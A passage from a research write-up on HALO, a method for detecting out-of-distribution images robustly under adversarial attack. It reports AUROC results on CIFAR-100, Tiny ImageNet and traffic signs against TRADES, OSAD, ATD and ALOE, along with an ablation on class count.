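The advantage of the outlier terms carried over only partly to CIFAR-100. At 8/255, HALO had the best average under both single attacks and was second to outlier exposure on clean images. Under the combined attack, however, it reached only 30.3%, behind TRADES at 32.4%, and no method exceeded 50% on any outlier set. In the CIFAR-100 ablation, adding the outlier terms to TRADES at $\beta = 3$ raised the clean AUROC from 69.5% to 77.2% but lowered the AUROC under the combined attack from 30.0% to 26.7%. The full HALO, with the helper and a slightly smaller $\beta$, raised the combined-attack AUROC only to 30.1%.

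With Tiny ImageNet as the inliers, HALO did poorly even at a radius of 2/255. It averaged 38.2% under the combined attack, while OSAD averaged 42.6%.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested whether the number of classes was the problem by training HALO on only the first 25, 50 or 75 classes of CIFAR-100. With 25 classes, the average under the combined attack was 35.9%, less than 6 points above the result with all 100. Using fewer classes also meant using fewer training images, which may have hidden some of the benefit. The team suspects that the size or variety of the dataset matters more, but has not tested this.

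Traffic signs were much easier, as in ALOE's original experiments. With textures as the only outliers and a radius of 8/255, HALO had an AUROC of 94.3% under the combined attack, compared with 81.0% for ATD, 59.5% for TRADES and 53.9% for ALOE.
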